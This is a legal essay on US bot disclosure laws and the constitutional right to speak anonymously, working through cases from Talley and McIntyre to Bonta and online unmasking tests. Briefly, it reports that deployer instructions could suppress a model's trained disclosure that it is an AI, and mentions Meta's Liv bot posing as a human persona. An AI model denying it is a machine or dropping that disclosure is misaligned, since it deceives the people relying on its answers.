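# Bot disclosure laws and the right to speak anonymously

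## What bot disclosure laws ask for and what anonymity hides

A bot disclosure law requires an automated speaker, such as a chatbot or a social media account run by software, to state that it is not human. California enacted one in 2018 for bots used to sell things or influence votes, and legislators there and in the US Senate have proposed broader ones. These laws must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In cases beginning with Talley v. California (1960), the Supreme Court has read that amendment to protect people who publish anonymously.

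A label that reads "automated account" does not name anyone. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, an early legal study of the subject, Lamo and Calo (2019) concede that a disclosure rule does not censor a message or, on its face, unmask the person behind the account, but they spend a good part of the article on how people could lose their anonymity anyway.

A bot here is an online account or application whose posts or actions come wholly or mostly from software. Lamo and Calo narrow the term to programs that start communication with the public, which excludes software that copies data from websites or buys event tickets. The narrower definition still covers a wide range of bots. One Twitter bot announced every earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or more, another looked for accidental haiku in other people's posts, and thousands of others were used to make people look popular.

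### Where the demand came from

Programs that pass for people date back at least to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Calls for a bot disclosure law are much newer and grew out of the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that Twitter bots favouring Donald Trump were four times as active as those favouring Hillary Clinton during the first debate, and five times as active by election day. Later investigations indicated that an organisation linked to the Russian government had used social media bots extensively to influence the vote. When Lamo and Calo wrote, it was still unknown how much difference the bots had made.

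In September 2017 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed in the New York Times that every bot should have to identify itself as nonhuman. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and hairdressers to book appointments and speaks with the "ums" and pauses of a person. A receptionist would probably not know that a machine was calling. By the end of that year California had passed a bot disclosure law, and the U.S. Senate had a bill called the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act.

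A bot label addresses the worry about Duplex's telephone calls better than the worry about the 2016 election. A receptionist who answers a Duplex call may not know that the caller is a bot, and a label supplies that fact. The complaint about 2016 was partly that a foreign state stood behind the accounts, and partly that large numbers of them made a candidate or a slogan look more popular than it was. A bot label doesn't reveal foreign backing, and it does little about numbers. Lamo and Calo point out that openly automated accounts can still pad a politician's following or flood a hashtag, because the harm comes from the total number of accounts.

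Chatbots have become much harder to tell from people. In 2019 Lamo and Calo wrote that telling the two apart was not hard, because chatbots conversed so poorly. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which large language models passed the Turing test in extended conversations under controlled conditions. In that test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. This change makes labels more useful. It also makes it harder for people accused of being bots to show that they are human, since talking like a human no longer proves much.

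### Automation, identity and sponsorship

Someone who comes across a message may want to know whether a machine produced it, who wrote it, and who directed or paid for it. American law mostly has separate rules for each of these facts. Bot disclosure laws cover automation. The city ordinance in Talley covered identity, since it required every handbill to carry a name and address. Several rules cover sponsorship. Campaign-finance law requires many election advertisements to carry a statement of attribution, and the Federal Trade Commission expects celebrities to disclose that a company is paying them to praise its product. Lobbyists must also report their clients and spending, and in 1954 the Supreme Court called public knowledge of who pays to influence legislation a vital national interest.

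One of these facts can be disclosed without the others. A novelist with a pen name hides an identity but not the fact that a human wrote the book. The earthquake bot was open about being automated, and could have been without naming its programmer. A single rule can also require two of the facts together. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill on bots by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an existing California law of this kind for automatic dialling machines. Before the machine plays its recording, a live human voice must give the name, address and telephone number of the business or organisation behind the call, and must say if the recording uses an artificial voice.

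Suppose an unsigned account criticizes a town's mayor several times a day. If software writes the posts, a bot law can require the account to disclose that, but not the operator's name or whether the mayor's opponent is paying. A campaign-finance rule could do the reverse, revealing the opponent's payments but not the use of software. If a retired teacher types every post by hand, the bot law requires nothing of the teacher, but if everyone in town obeyed the law, readers could infer from the lack of a disclosure that a person was writing.

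Enforcement can expose the second fact, the author's name. If the mayor reports the account as an unlabelled bot, a prosecutor can investigate only by finding out who is behind it. Lamo and Calo, who discuss a very similar case, knew of no official way for account holders to prove that they are human without revealing their identity.

### Who carries the duty, and what sets it off

A disclosure statute must specify who has the duty to disclose. The obvious choice is the deployer, the person or company that uses the bot, such as a clinic whose software phones its patients. A legislature could instead choose the provider, which builds the AI system, or the platform where the bot appears.

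California's AB 410, as introduced in 2025, required the bot itself to make the disclosure. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, objected that the bill's definitions might imply that an AI system is a legal person, and the bill's author agreed to amendments that place the duty on "a person who uses a bot". The 2018 law expressly imposes no duty on platforms. AB 410 as introduced would have deleted that exemption, but the committee understood the deletion to cover platforms only when they run their own bots.

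Who should bear the duty also depends on the disclosure technique. Gausen and colleagues observe that a label in a chat window is easy to add but relies on the deployer or platform, and a downstream deployer can leave it off. A watermark hidden in synthetic audio needs the provider to embed it and someone else to check for it. Training the model to disclose that it is an AI puts most of the work on the provider, but the behaviour can carry over to products the provider never sees. That advantage is fragile at present, because instructions from a deployer could suppress the disclosure almost entirely in the same researchers' tests.

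Legislators must also decide what triggers the duty to disclose. California's 2018 law applies only when someone intends to mislead another person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote. AB 410 would require a bot to disclose when it first communicates with a person, whatever the subject, and to answer truthfully if asked. Gausen and colleagues would base their whole scheme on answering when asked, partly so that people who enjoy role-play with a chatbot can do so without interruption. Under their definition, a chatbot must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully but may stay in character when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", because that question is about a role.

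These triggers give quite different results for the account that criticises the mayor. An intent rule requires the prosecutor to prove what the operator was trying to do. Under a contact rule, intent is irrelevant, and the haiku bot may need a label as well. The amended AB 410 narrows this a little by covering only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which would exclude a cartoon character in a video game. A direct-question rule applies only once somebody asks, so an account that only broadcasts may never have to answer anyone.

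The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the committee that a disclosure duty covering all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment. The committee called this debatable, and the debate depends on a few legal terms.

### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment restrains government conduct, which lawyers call state action. A city that fines someone for operating an unlabelled bot has to comply with the amendment, but a social media company that deletes the same bot under its own rules generally does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, adds that officials may not avoid this restraint by coercing a private company into suppressing someone's speech. The amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. For example, a public school may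 not make a pupil recite the Pledge of Allegiance. A law that requires the statement "I am a bot" also compels speech.

A content-based law regulates speech because of its subject or message. A ban on sound trucks for political speech alone is content-based, even if it treats every party the same. A content-neutral law regulates something else, such as the hour, the place or the volume, as a limit on the loudness of concerts in a park does. Courts are most hostile to content-based laws that favour one opinion over another, which they call viewpoint discrimination.

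On these definitions, a bot law confined to sales and elections is content-based, because an official has to look at what the bot is saying to know whether the law applies. Lamo and Calo advise legislatures to target particular kinds of bot and particular harms, but they note that a legislature that does so can no longer argue that its law is content-neutral. A blanket law may also be content-based. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reads a 2018 Supreme Court decision as suggesting that requiring a particular message is itself a content-based regulation.

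A person can challenge a law on its face, asking a court to hold it invalid generally, or as applied, asking only for protection in their own circumstances. The US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) was a facial challenge. A trade association for the pornography industry, several website companies and a performer sued to stop Texas from enforcing a law requiring certain sexually explicit websites to verify that visitors are adults. *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026) was an as-applied challenge. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, objected to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for young people as the state applied it to talk therapy. The Supreme Court held that the ban, applied in that way, regulates speech based on viewpoint. According to SCOTUSblog, the vote was eight to one, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a tougher test.

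Facial challenges are hard to win. Since Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a challenger who argues that a law covers too much protected speech has had to address the full range of situations it applies to and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A bot law with many legitimate uses against fraudulent sellers could therefore survive a facial challenge and still be found unconstitutional as applied to a single artist or political critic.

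The tougher test in Chiles is one of several levels of scrutiny. Each compares the government's purpose with the means it chose, and they differ in how close a match they require. The Texas age-check law is a convenient illustration because three courts tested it at three levels:

- The trial court applied strict scrutiny, the usual test for content-based laws. The government must prove that its law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Texas lost, because encouraging parents to install filtering software would have restricted less speech.
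- The appeals court applied rational-basis review, the minimum that every law has to meet. Any reasonably conceivable set of facts that could justify the law will do, and Texas won.
- The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for content-neutral laws and for laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas won again, by six votes to three. The availability of filtering software no longer decided the matter, since this test does not demand the least restrictive means.

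Two further tests apply specifically to disclosure. One, exacting scrutiny, requires a substantial relation between the law and a sufficiently important interest. Federal campaign-finance disclosure has generally passed it. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court added a requirement of narrow tailoring and struck down a state rule that made charities routinely hand over donor information. Judges have also used "exacting" for what amounts to strict scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), a case about unsigned campaign leaflets.

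The most lenient disclosure test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985) and applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government may require a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services if the requirement is not unduly burdensome and reasonably relates to preventing deception (many courts accept other purposes too). Nutrition labels are a familiar example. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a notice that California required of licensed pregnancy clinics, because the notice did not concern the services those clinics provided. Requiring a shop to disclose that its chatbot is a chatbot seems closer to requiring a nutrition label. But the mayor's critic is not selling anything, so a state that wants a label on the critic's account will have to meet one of the harder tests.

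## The right to speak without giving a name

The mayor's anonymous critic relies on a right that the Constitution does not mention. The Supreme Court has developed it case by case since 1958. Almost from the start, the justices have disagreed about whether it protects everyone who prefers to be anonymous or only people who have something to fear from being named.

### Fear of reprisal

The earliest of these cases concerned a membership list. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, from the state because it had never registered there as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge ordered it to produce many records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP eventually handed over nearly everything except the names of ordinary members. The judge held it in contempt and raised its fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

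The Supreme Court overturned the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The NAACP had shown, and the state did not dispute, that members whose names had been revealed in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama argued that private citizens had done this, not the government. Justice John Marshall Harlan answered that the private pressure could begin only after the state had forced the NAACP to reveal the names. He also found that the names would add very little to the state's case. Alabama wanted to establish whether the NAACP was doing business there, and the NAACP had already admitted to operating in the state since 1918.

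Harlan kept the holding narrow. The NAACP did not object to naming its officers and employees, and did not claim general immunity from investigation. The Court also left in place a 1928 decision that had allowed New York to demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership roll because of the Klan's violence and intimidation.

Two years later the Court extended the protection from members to authors. A 1932 Los Angeles ordinance banned any handbill that lacked the names and addresses of the people who produced it and had it distributed. A man named Talley handed out leaflets urging a boycott of merchants who stocked goods from manufacturers that denied equal job opportunities to racial minorities. The leaflets named a group, National Consumers Mobilization, and gave a post office box and a telephone number, but the ordinance also required the true names of the people behind the group. A municipal court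 fined Talley $10.

In *Talley v. California* (1960), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that a Los Angeles ordinance requiring names on handbills was void on its face. His opinion relies heavily on history. English authorities had John Lilburne whipped and pilloried for refusing to answer questions about the secret distribution of books, and the Federalist Papers, which argued for adopting the Constitution, appeared under an invented name. Los Angeles said it needed names to trace people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. But the ordinance covered honest handbills too, and Black declined to say whether a law limited to those abuses would be valid.

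Nothing in the record suggested that signing would have put Talley in danger, as Justice Tom Clark pointed out in a dissent joined by two colleagues. The NAACP had proved reprisals but Talley had not alleged any, so Clark saw no restraint on speech to weigh against the city's reasons. He supported Talley's freedom of speech but "not his freedom of anonymity", and noted that thirty-six states had laws against anonymous election literature. Black's opinion did not mention those laws, and the Court did not rule on one until thirty-five years later.

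### Margaret McIntyre's leaflets

On 27 April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a proposed school tax at a public meeting in a middle school in Westerville, Ohio, where the superintendent was going to discuss the tax. She had written the leaflets on her home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. She signed some with her name and others only as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Her son and a friend put a few on windshields in the car park, but otherwise she worked alone. Nobody has suggested that the leaflets contained anything false.

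A school official who supported the tax told McIntyre that her unsigned leaflets broke Ohio's election law. She handed out more the next evening. Voters rejected the tax twice before approving it in November 1988. Five months later, the same official filed a complaint, and the Ohio Elections Commission fined McIntyre $100. Ohio's highest court upheld the fine, reasoning that the signature requirement was a minor burden that did not change the message. McIntyre died during the litigation, and her executor continued the case.

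Ohio's statute was narrower than the Los Angeles ordinance because it covered only material meant to influence voters. In the Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that *Talley* did not settle the matter and began his analysis with literature. Mark Twain and George Eliot published under assumed names, and authors are generally free to do so whatever their motive. Stevens concluded that choosing anonymity is like "other decisions concerning omissions or additions to the content of a publication".

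If the author's name is part of the content, then a law requiring a name dictates content. Ohio's law was also content-based in that it required names only on documents about elections. Stevens described McIntyre's leafleting as the essence of First Amendment expression and applied exacting scrutiny, which in this opinion required the law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest.

Ohio said it wanted to inform voters. Stevens replied that a state may not make a writer include statements she would leave out merely because voters might find them relevant. In 1974 the Court had already refused to let a state force newspapers to print replies from candidates they criticised. He added that a private citizen's name is of little use to readers who have never heard of her, and that readers can see for themselves that a leaflet is anonymous and give it less weight.

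Stevens took Ohio's interest in preventing fraud and libel more seriously, especially during a campaign. But Ohio already prohibited knowingly false campaign statements directly. The signature rule only helped to enforce those prohibitions, and a determined liar could evade it by printing a false name. It also covered truthful leaflets, individuals with modest means, ballot measures that carry little risk of libel or corruption, and material distributed months before a vote.

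McIntyre's side won seven to two, but the majority did not rule out every signature law. Stevens wrote that a state's enforcement needs "might justify a more limited identification requirement". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, concurring, stressed that the Court was not deciding whether a state could require names in "other, larger circumstances". Neither described what such a requirement would look like. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that it might take decades to define the new right.

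### What the founders' pen names prove

Justice Clarence Thomas voted with the majority but considered the example of George Eliot irrelevant. He asked what Americans understood by the freedom of speech and of the press when they adopted the First Amendment in 1791. No record survives of the First Congress discussing anonymous political writing, so Thomas looked at earlier disputes over it. In 1779 the physician Benjamin Rush, writing in a newspaper as "Leonidas", accused members of the Continental Congress of fraud and embezzlement. A delegate moved to summon the printer for questioning. Other delegates objected that this invaded the liberty of the press, and the motion did not pass. In the same year the upper house of New Jersey's legislature ordered a printer to name a satirist. The printer refused, and the lower house supported him.

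Thomas gave most weight to a dispute from October 1787. It began when an anonymous writer in Boston warned that emissaries of "foreign enemies" would fill the newspapers with objections to the proposed Constitution. Benjamin Russell, a Boston editor who favoured the Constitution, then announced that he would print its opponents only if they left a name he could make public. The opponents, known as Anti-Federalists, denounced this in several states as an attack on press freedom, and Russell soon backed down. Since the Anti-Federalists also led the demand for a Bill of Rights, Thomas inferred that people on both sides understood press freedom to include publishing without a name.

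Scalia, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist in dissent, replied that a common practice is not necessarily a constitutional right. He argued that Russell was a private editor whose rule applied to only one side of the debate, that the incidents of 1779 were about punishing criticism of the government, and that none of the evidence concerned a rule for elections. Scalia gave more weight to later legislation. Massachusetts passed a signature law for election material in 1890, at least twenty-four states had one by the end of the First World War, and by 1995 every state except California did.

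Scalia has a point about elections, since nobody in the founding period seems to have debated a law requiring signatures on campaign literature. But Thomas's evidence about anonymity in general is better than Scalia allows, though Thomas himself wished the record were fuller. In 1779, printers faced officials who were trying to identify an author, and legislators objected on grounds of press freedom.

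Scalia also argued on practical grounds that people who must sign are less likely to lie, and that an enforcement officer can spot a missing name immediately, whereas proving a falsehood takes work. (An unlabelled bot cannot be spotted immediately, because its posts look like anyone else's.) He added that anonymity allows tricks, such as circulating a tasteless attack on one's own candidate so that voters will blame the opponent. He would have exempted people in real danger, as the Court had exempted the Socialist Workers Party in 1982. McIntyre did not need an exemption, because she had signed some of her leaflets and had meant to sign them all.

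### Clipboards and doorsteps

The Court applied McIntyre twice in the next seven years, both times to people speaking face to face. Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation (1999) concerned Colorado's rules for people who collect signatures to put a measure on the ballot. Each collector had to wear a badge showing their name, whether they were a volunteer or paid, and, if paid, who paid them. The Court struck down the name requirement. Ginsburg wrote that the badge made collectors reveal their names while delivering a message that might anger the person in front of them. Colorado could still trace wrongdoers because every collector also had to sign an affidavit submitted with the petition.

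The justices did not decide whether Colorado could keep the badge's other requirements. A badge that reads "paid" or "volunteer" discloses a category without a name, so it is unusually similar to a bot label.

In Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton (2002), Jehovah's Witnesses challenged an Ohio village that required anyone promoting a cause door to door to get a permit first. The permit was free, but applicants had to fill in a form that the public could inspect. Stevens, again writing for the Court, acknowledged that canvassers show their faces on the doorstep. But they may still be strangers to the householder, and a permit with a name on it removes that anonymity. Stevens also found it offensive to a free society that a citizen should have to notify the government before talking to her neighbours. The village's concern about crime did not persuade the Court, since a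 criminal could give a false name or pose as someone who needed no permit. Stevens suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and fundraising might have survived.

### Four reasons for protecting anonymity

These opinions contain several reasons for protecting anonymity, and what a challenger has to prove depends on which of them a court accepts.

Protection from retaliation is the basis of NAACP v. Alabama, where the members had evidence of past reprisals. The Court relied on the same reason in Talley without requiring such evidence. It also explains the badge ruling, since an angry passer-by could use the name on a badge to retaliate. If this were the only reason to protect anonymity, McIntyre would probably have lost, because she did not fear retaliation.

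She won mainly on the ground that an author may decide what to include in a message. This reason doesn't depend on fear or any other particular motive. It is also the broadest reason, since people who object to a compelled statement would nearly always rather leave it out. Courts do uphold many compelled statements, so it cannot decide a case by itself.

In McIntyre, the Supreme Court also gave a reason for protecting anonymity that has more to do with readers. An unpopular person may want an argument considered before the audience learns who is making it. Stevens compared this with law professors grading exams without knowing whose they are. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people reading a political argument often have good reason to want to know who is making it. The Court conceded in the same passage that a speaker's identity matters to many attempts to persuade.

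Privacy plays a part in several of the cases. Harlan wrote in 1958 that people may need privacy to associate at all, and Stevens listed a simple wish for privacy among an author's possible motives for anonymity. Watchtower comes closest to treating the loss of privacy as an injury in itself. A Jehovah's Witness who has to register with the mayor's office before discussing religion loses some privacy even if nobody reads the form.

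The main disagreement is over whether to recognise a general right or only an exemption for people in danger. An exemption weakens disclosure laws less, and Clark and Scalia both thought it sufficient. But it requires a person who fears exposure to come forward and prove the danger, perhaps before any reprisal has happened. In 1958 the Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem by letting the NAACP assert its members' rights for them, because members would have lost their anonymity by claiming it in person. A lone leafleteer or blogger usually has no organisation that can do this for them.

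### Leaflets and campaign money

Federal law had long required people who spend money on campaigns to report it. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976) the Court upheld this requirement even for people who spend independently of any candidate, and Ohio argued that McIntyre's case was no different. Stevens replied that a leaflet is a personal statement, so a signature ties its author to every thought in it, while a spending report shows only how much was spent and on what. Stevens wrote that money is "less specific, less personal, and less provocative than a handbill", and therefore less likely to bring retaliation. The government's interest was also stronger in Buckley, because the reports could expose people who were buying favours from a future officeholder, whereas a school tax referendum has no candidate to bribe.

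Scalia thought the contrast was inaccurate. Like the spenders covered by the federal statute, McIntyre had spent money, in her case to pay a printer. The statute required spenders to report who received their money, the amount, date and purpose of each payment, and the candidate it was meant to help. Anyone with that information could often work out which message the spender had paid for.

Later decisions made the line harder to explain. Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010) freed corporations to spend on elections, but the Court also upheld the rules on identifying them, by eight votes to one, with Thomas dissenting. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a critical film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television, and the advertisements had to state who was responsible for them. The Court held that the public's interest in knowing who is speaking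 about a candidate was enough by itself to justify this requirement. Fifteen years earlier, in McIntyre's case, it had called the same kind of interest plainly insufficient. One can explain the different results by the fact that one speaker was an organisation buying broadcast time and the other a parent at a school meeting, but the reasoning in the two opinions is hard to reconcile.

Doe v. Reed (2010) set another limit. Opponents of a Washington law that gave domestic partners the rights of spouses had collected signatures to force a referendum on it. Other groups requested the petitions under the state's public records act, and some planned to post the signers' names online. The Court agreed that signing a petition expresses a view, but it upheld disclosure of referendum petitions in general because publicity helps catch forged and mistaken signatures. Signers who could show a reasonable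 probability of threats or harassment could still ask for an exemption, which is roughly the system Scalia had wanted for leaflets.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to send the state attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The trial court had found little evidence that investigators relied on these lists to detect fraud, and had found that the state could not keep them confidential. The appeals court upheld the rule because collecting the lists in advance made investigations more efficient. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three and added narrow tailoring to the exacting scrutiny test. A state now has to show more than convenience to justify collecting everyone's names in case it later needs a few.

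Chief Justice John Roberts also thought social media had made exposure more dangerous for donors, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in her dissent that the ruling could extend to campaign contributions. A UC Law SF commentary, *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California's Charitable Donors Disclosure Law*, also described the ruling as a threat to campaign finance disclosure.

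The prediction that money attracts less retaliation has become less convincing. Smith's Cato Institute essay *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* describes a group that used campaign finance reports in 2008 to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors, threatening to publish their names if they kept giving. Donor reports once kept in filing cabinets are now searchable, and someone who wants to harass opponents may find a donor list more useful than a leaflet.

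The line is still law, and it still makes sense in extreme cases. A handwritten sign differs from a million-dollar television campaign in most of the ways Stevens described. The line is harder to apply when somebody pays twenty dollars to show a homemade political post to more people. Lower courts have struggled with this. In 2004 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld an Indiana law requiring political advertisements to identify who paid for them. That year the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, struck down a comparable Nevada law, distinguishing a name on the publication itself from a report that the speaker files afterwards. That distinction is probably easier to defend than one based on money, though Citizens United limits it too, since the disclaimers in that case had to appear in the advertisements themselves.

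### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Texas age-check case, concerned the anonymity of an audience, since visitors to a website may have to show a government identity document. Thomas, writing for the majority, held that nobody has a First Amendment right to view material that is obscene for minors without proving their age. He therefore treated the burden on adults as incidental, and held that the possible embarrassment of identifying oneself did not raise the level of scrutiny. Texas also barred the companies doing the checks from keeping the identifying information. Paxton leaves McIntyre intact because its reasoning depends on the state's power to keep this material from children. But it shows that a majority of the justices will accept an identity check that they regard as part of enforcing a valid restriction.

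Ten months later the Court was much more protective of donors. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide or refer for abortions. The state's attorney general suspected it misled donors about this and issued a subpoena for twenty-eight categories of documents. One demand would have revealed the name, telephone number, address and employer of everyone who had donated by any means other than one webpage. The state had received no complaints from the public about the group.

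The lower federal courts refused to hear First Choice's constitutional claim because no state court had yet ordered it to produce the names. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that donors start to hesitate when an official demands their names, well before any judge enforces the demand. A possible order keeping the names confidential did not remove the injury, because many donors would fear the attorney general's office itself. The fact that one webpage remained private did not help New Jersey either, because if it did, the government could push disfavoured groups into whatever channel it preferred.

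The Supreme Court decided only that First Choice may sue. It sent the case back to the appeals court, and whether the subpoena violates the First Amendment is still open. The case concerns an organisation and its supporters. An individual author who receives a similar demand could argue by analogy that the harm begins with the demand, but Gorsuch did not have to address that situation in his opinion.

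### Unmasking online speakers

Most anonymous speakers online are anonymous only to their readers, since a platform may have an email address and an internet provider can often match a connection to a customer. Someone who wants to sue over a post therefore files a case against "John Doe" and subpoenas the platform or provider for the speaker's identity. A subpoena in a private lawsuit still involves the First Amendment, because a court enforces it. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that constitutional limits applied to Alabama even when it acted through a judge.

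State courts wrote the leading tests. In Dendrite International v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey software company wanted to identify a person who had criticised its accounting on a Yahoo message board. The appeals court set out what a plaintiff must do before a judge orders disclosure:

1. Try to notify the anonymous poster, for instance with a message on the same board, and allow time to respond.
2. Identify the exact statements that are supposed to be unlawful.
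3. Show that the complaint states a valid claim, and produce evidence for each element of it.
4. If the plaintiff gets this far, the judge weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. On the same day, the same court allowed another company, Immunomedics, to identify a poster who appeared to be an employee breaking a confidentiality agreement. The test therefore screens out weak claims without making anonymous posters immune.

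Doe v. Cahill (2005) resembles the case of the mayor's critic. Someone calling himself "Proud Citizen" wrote on a local website that Patrick Cahill, a town councilman in Smyrna, Delaware, was paranoid and showed signs of mental deterioration. A trial judge allowed Cahill to obtain the poster's name because he was suing in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court found that standard too easy to meet, since a plaintiff can sincerely bring a hopeless case just to identify a critic. It required notice to the poster and enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge discards claims that could not succeed at trial. Cahill did not have to prove what the poster knew or believed, because he could hardly do that without knowing who the poster was. He still lost, because no reasonable reader of an angry local forum would have taken the posts as statements of fact.

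Cahill drops Dendrite's final balancing step because the Delaware court thought that the evidence requirement already balanced the two sides' interests. The results of Cahill's test are easier to predict, but Dendrite lets a judge protect a poster in unusual danger even when the plaintiff has a decent case. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit suggested that the standard should depend on the kind of speech, with less protection for commercial speech than for political criticism.

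Both tests apply to lawsuits by private plaintiffs. When the government investigates a crime, a speaker may get far less protection. In 2017 a federal grand jury in Arizona was investigating possible fraud by a contractor that ran health programmes for veterans. It subpoenaed Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously, for information identifying the people who had written eight reviews. The reviewers were potential witnesses, and nobody had accused them of unlawful speech. Glassdoor asked for a test requiring the government to show a compelling need. The Ninth Circuit instead applied a 1972 Supreme Court decision about journalists' confidential sources and enforced the subpoena, because nothing suggested the grand jury was acting in bad faith. That is close to the standard that Delaware's Supreme Court had rejected as too weak in a private lawsuit. A bot law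 could lead to demands for a speaker's identity in private lawsuits or criminal investigations, depending on who enforces it and whether a violation is a crime.

### Anonymity in other legal systems

Other countries reach different answers, sometimes by weighing the drawbacks of identification more openly. In August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. It found that illegal posts had not clearly fallen, that users had moved to foreign sites, and that the stored personal data was at risk of being leaked. Brazil's constitution protects free expression of thought and forbids anonymity in the same clause. The European Court of Human Rights treats anonymity as valuable but has sometimes required states to be able to lift it. In K.U. v. Finland (2008) it ruled against Finland because the law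 gave the police no way to identify whoever had placed a sexual advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. In 2021 it ruled against Austria, whose courts had ordered a newspaper to identify online commenters without properly weighing the commenters' interest in staying anonymous.

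## Whether hiding that a speaker is a machine is protected

None of the Supreme Court's anonymity cases involved someone who wanted to hide that a machine was speaking. A person who claims a right to run an unlabelled bot has to build the claim out of cases about names, in roughly these steps:

1. A speaker may leave out facts about where a message comes from.
2. That software produced the message is such a fact.
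3. A person speaks through the bot.
4. So that person may leave out the fact that it is a bot.

Margaret McIntyre won the right to leave her name off a leaflet because Ohio's reasons for requiring it were too weak, not because the right is absolute. If every step in the argument for extending that protection to bots holds, a state has to justify a bot label in a similar way; otherwise, the label is easier to justify.

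### A missing name and a missing label

McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission gives some support to the claim that a speaker may hide being a machine, because Justice Stevens treated an author's name as part of the content that the author controls. But the Court later upheld a rule requiring Citizens United to say in its advertisements who was responsible for them. The Court also hasn't decided whether a speaker may withhold a category, such as being a machine, as well as a name. It left that question about categories open in Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation, which concerned the badges Colorado required petition circulators to wear.

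A bot label also reveals a category without naming anyone, so an angry reader who learns that an account is automated has no one to threaten or get fired. Fear of retaliation may give operators a reason to hide their names, but it gives most of them no reason to hide the automation. Privacy gives them little reason either, because the label reveals only that somebody used a common kind of software. The remaining reasons are the author's control over content and the wish to have readers consider an argument before they learn something that might prejudice them.

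Both of those reasons apply less well to hiding that a speaker is a machine than to hiding a name. Someone who finds no name on a leaflet knows that a fact is missing and can allow for it, but someone who finds no label on a bot's account will normally assume, wrongly, that a person wrote the posts. This is probably the best argument against treating automation like a name.

The fact that an undisclosed bot misleads people doesn't settle whether hiding it is protected, because pen names mislead people too. George Eliot's first readers had reason to think the author was a man, and Justice Stevens cited her with approval in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission. Readers may also stop assuming that an unlabelled account is human as they get used to bots.

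A false answer is harder to defend than silence. A bot that says "yes" when asked whether it is human is making a false statement, not just withholding a fact. Liv, a Facebook bot from Meta, also made a false claim when it presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its programmers were mostly white, and critics accused Meta of "digital blackface". In United States v. Alvarez (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, the Supreme Court held that a false statement does not lose all protection merely because it is false. An operator whose bot lies may therefore still have a First Amendment defence, but it cannot rest on the right to omit information.

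### When the doubt is part of the work

Some accounts depend on the audience not knowing whether the speaker is a machine. Lamo and Calo give the example of @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posted ideas for magical realist stories and that might or might not have been automated. They compare such accounts to science fiction in which the drama depends on whether a character is human. Requiring the artist to disclose the answer ends the uncertainty the work is about, and the artist can't easily recreate it elsewhere, whereas a shop that has to label its chatbot can still advertise on a billboard.

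This artist arguably has a better claim than McIntyre had, because the bot label changes what the art account is about, while McIntyre's argument against the school tax would have been the same with her name on the leaflet.

Many frauds also depend on concealment. A romance scammer needs it even more than the artist does, so a court can't protect an operator just because a label would ruin the project. The court would do better to ask what the operator leads the audience to believe. The art account invites followers to wonder whether they are reading a machine, while the scammer tries to convince victims that their lover is human in order to take their money.

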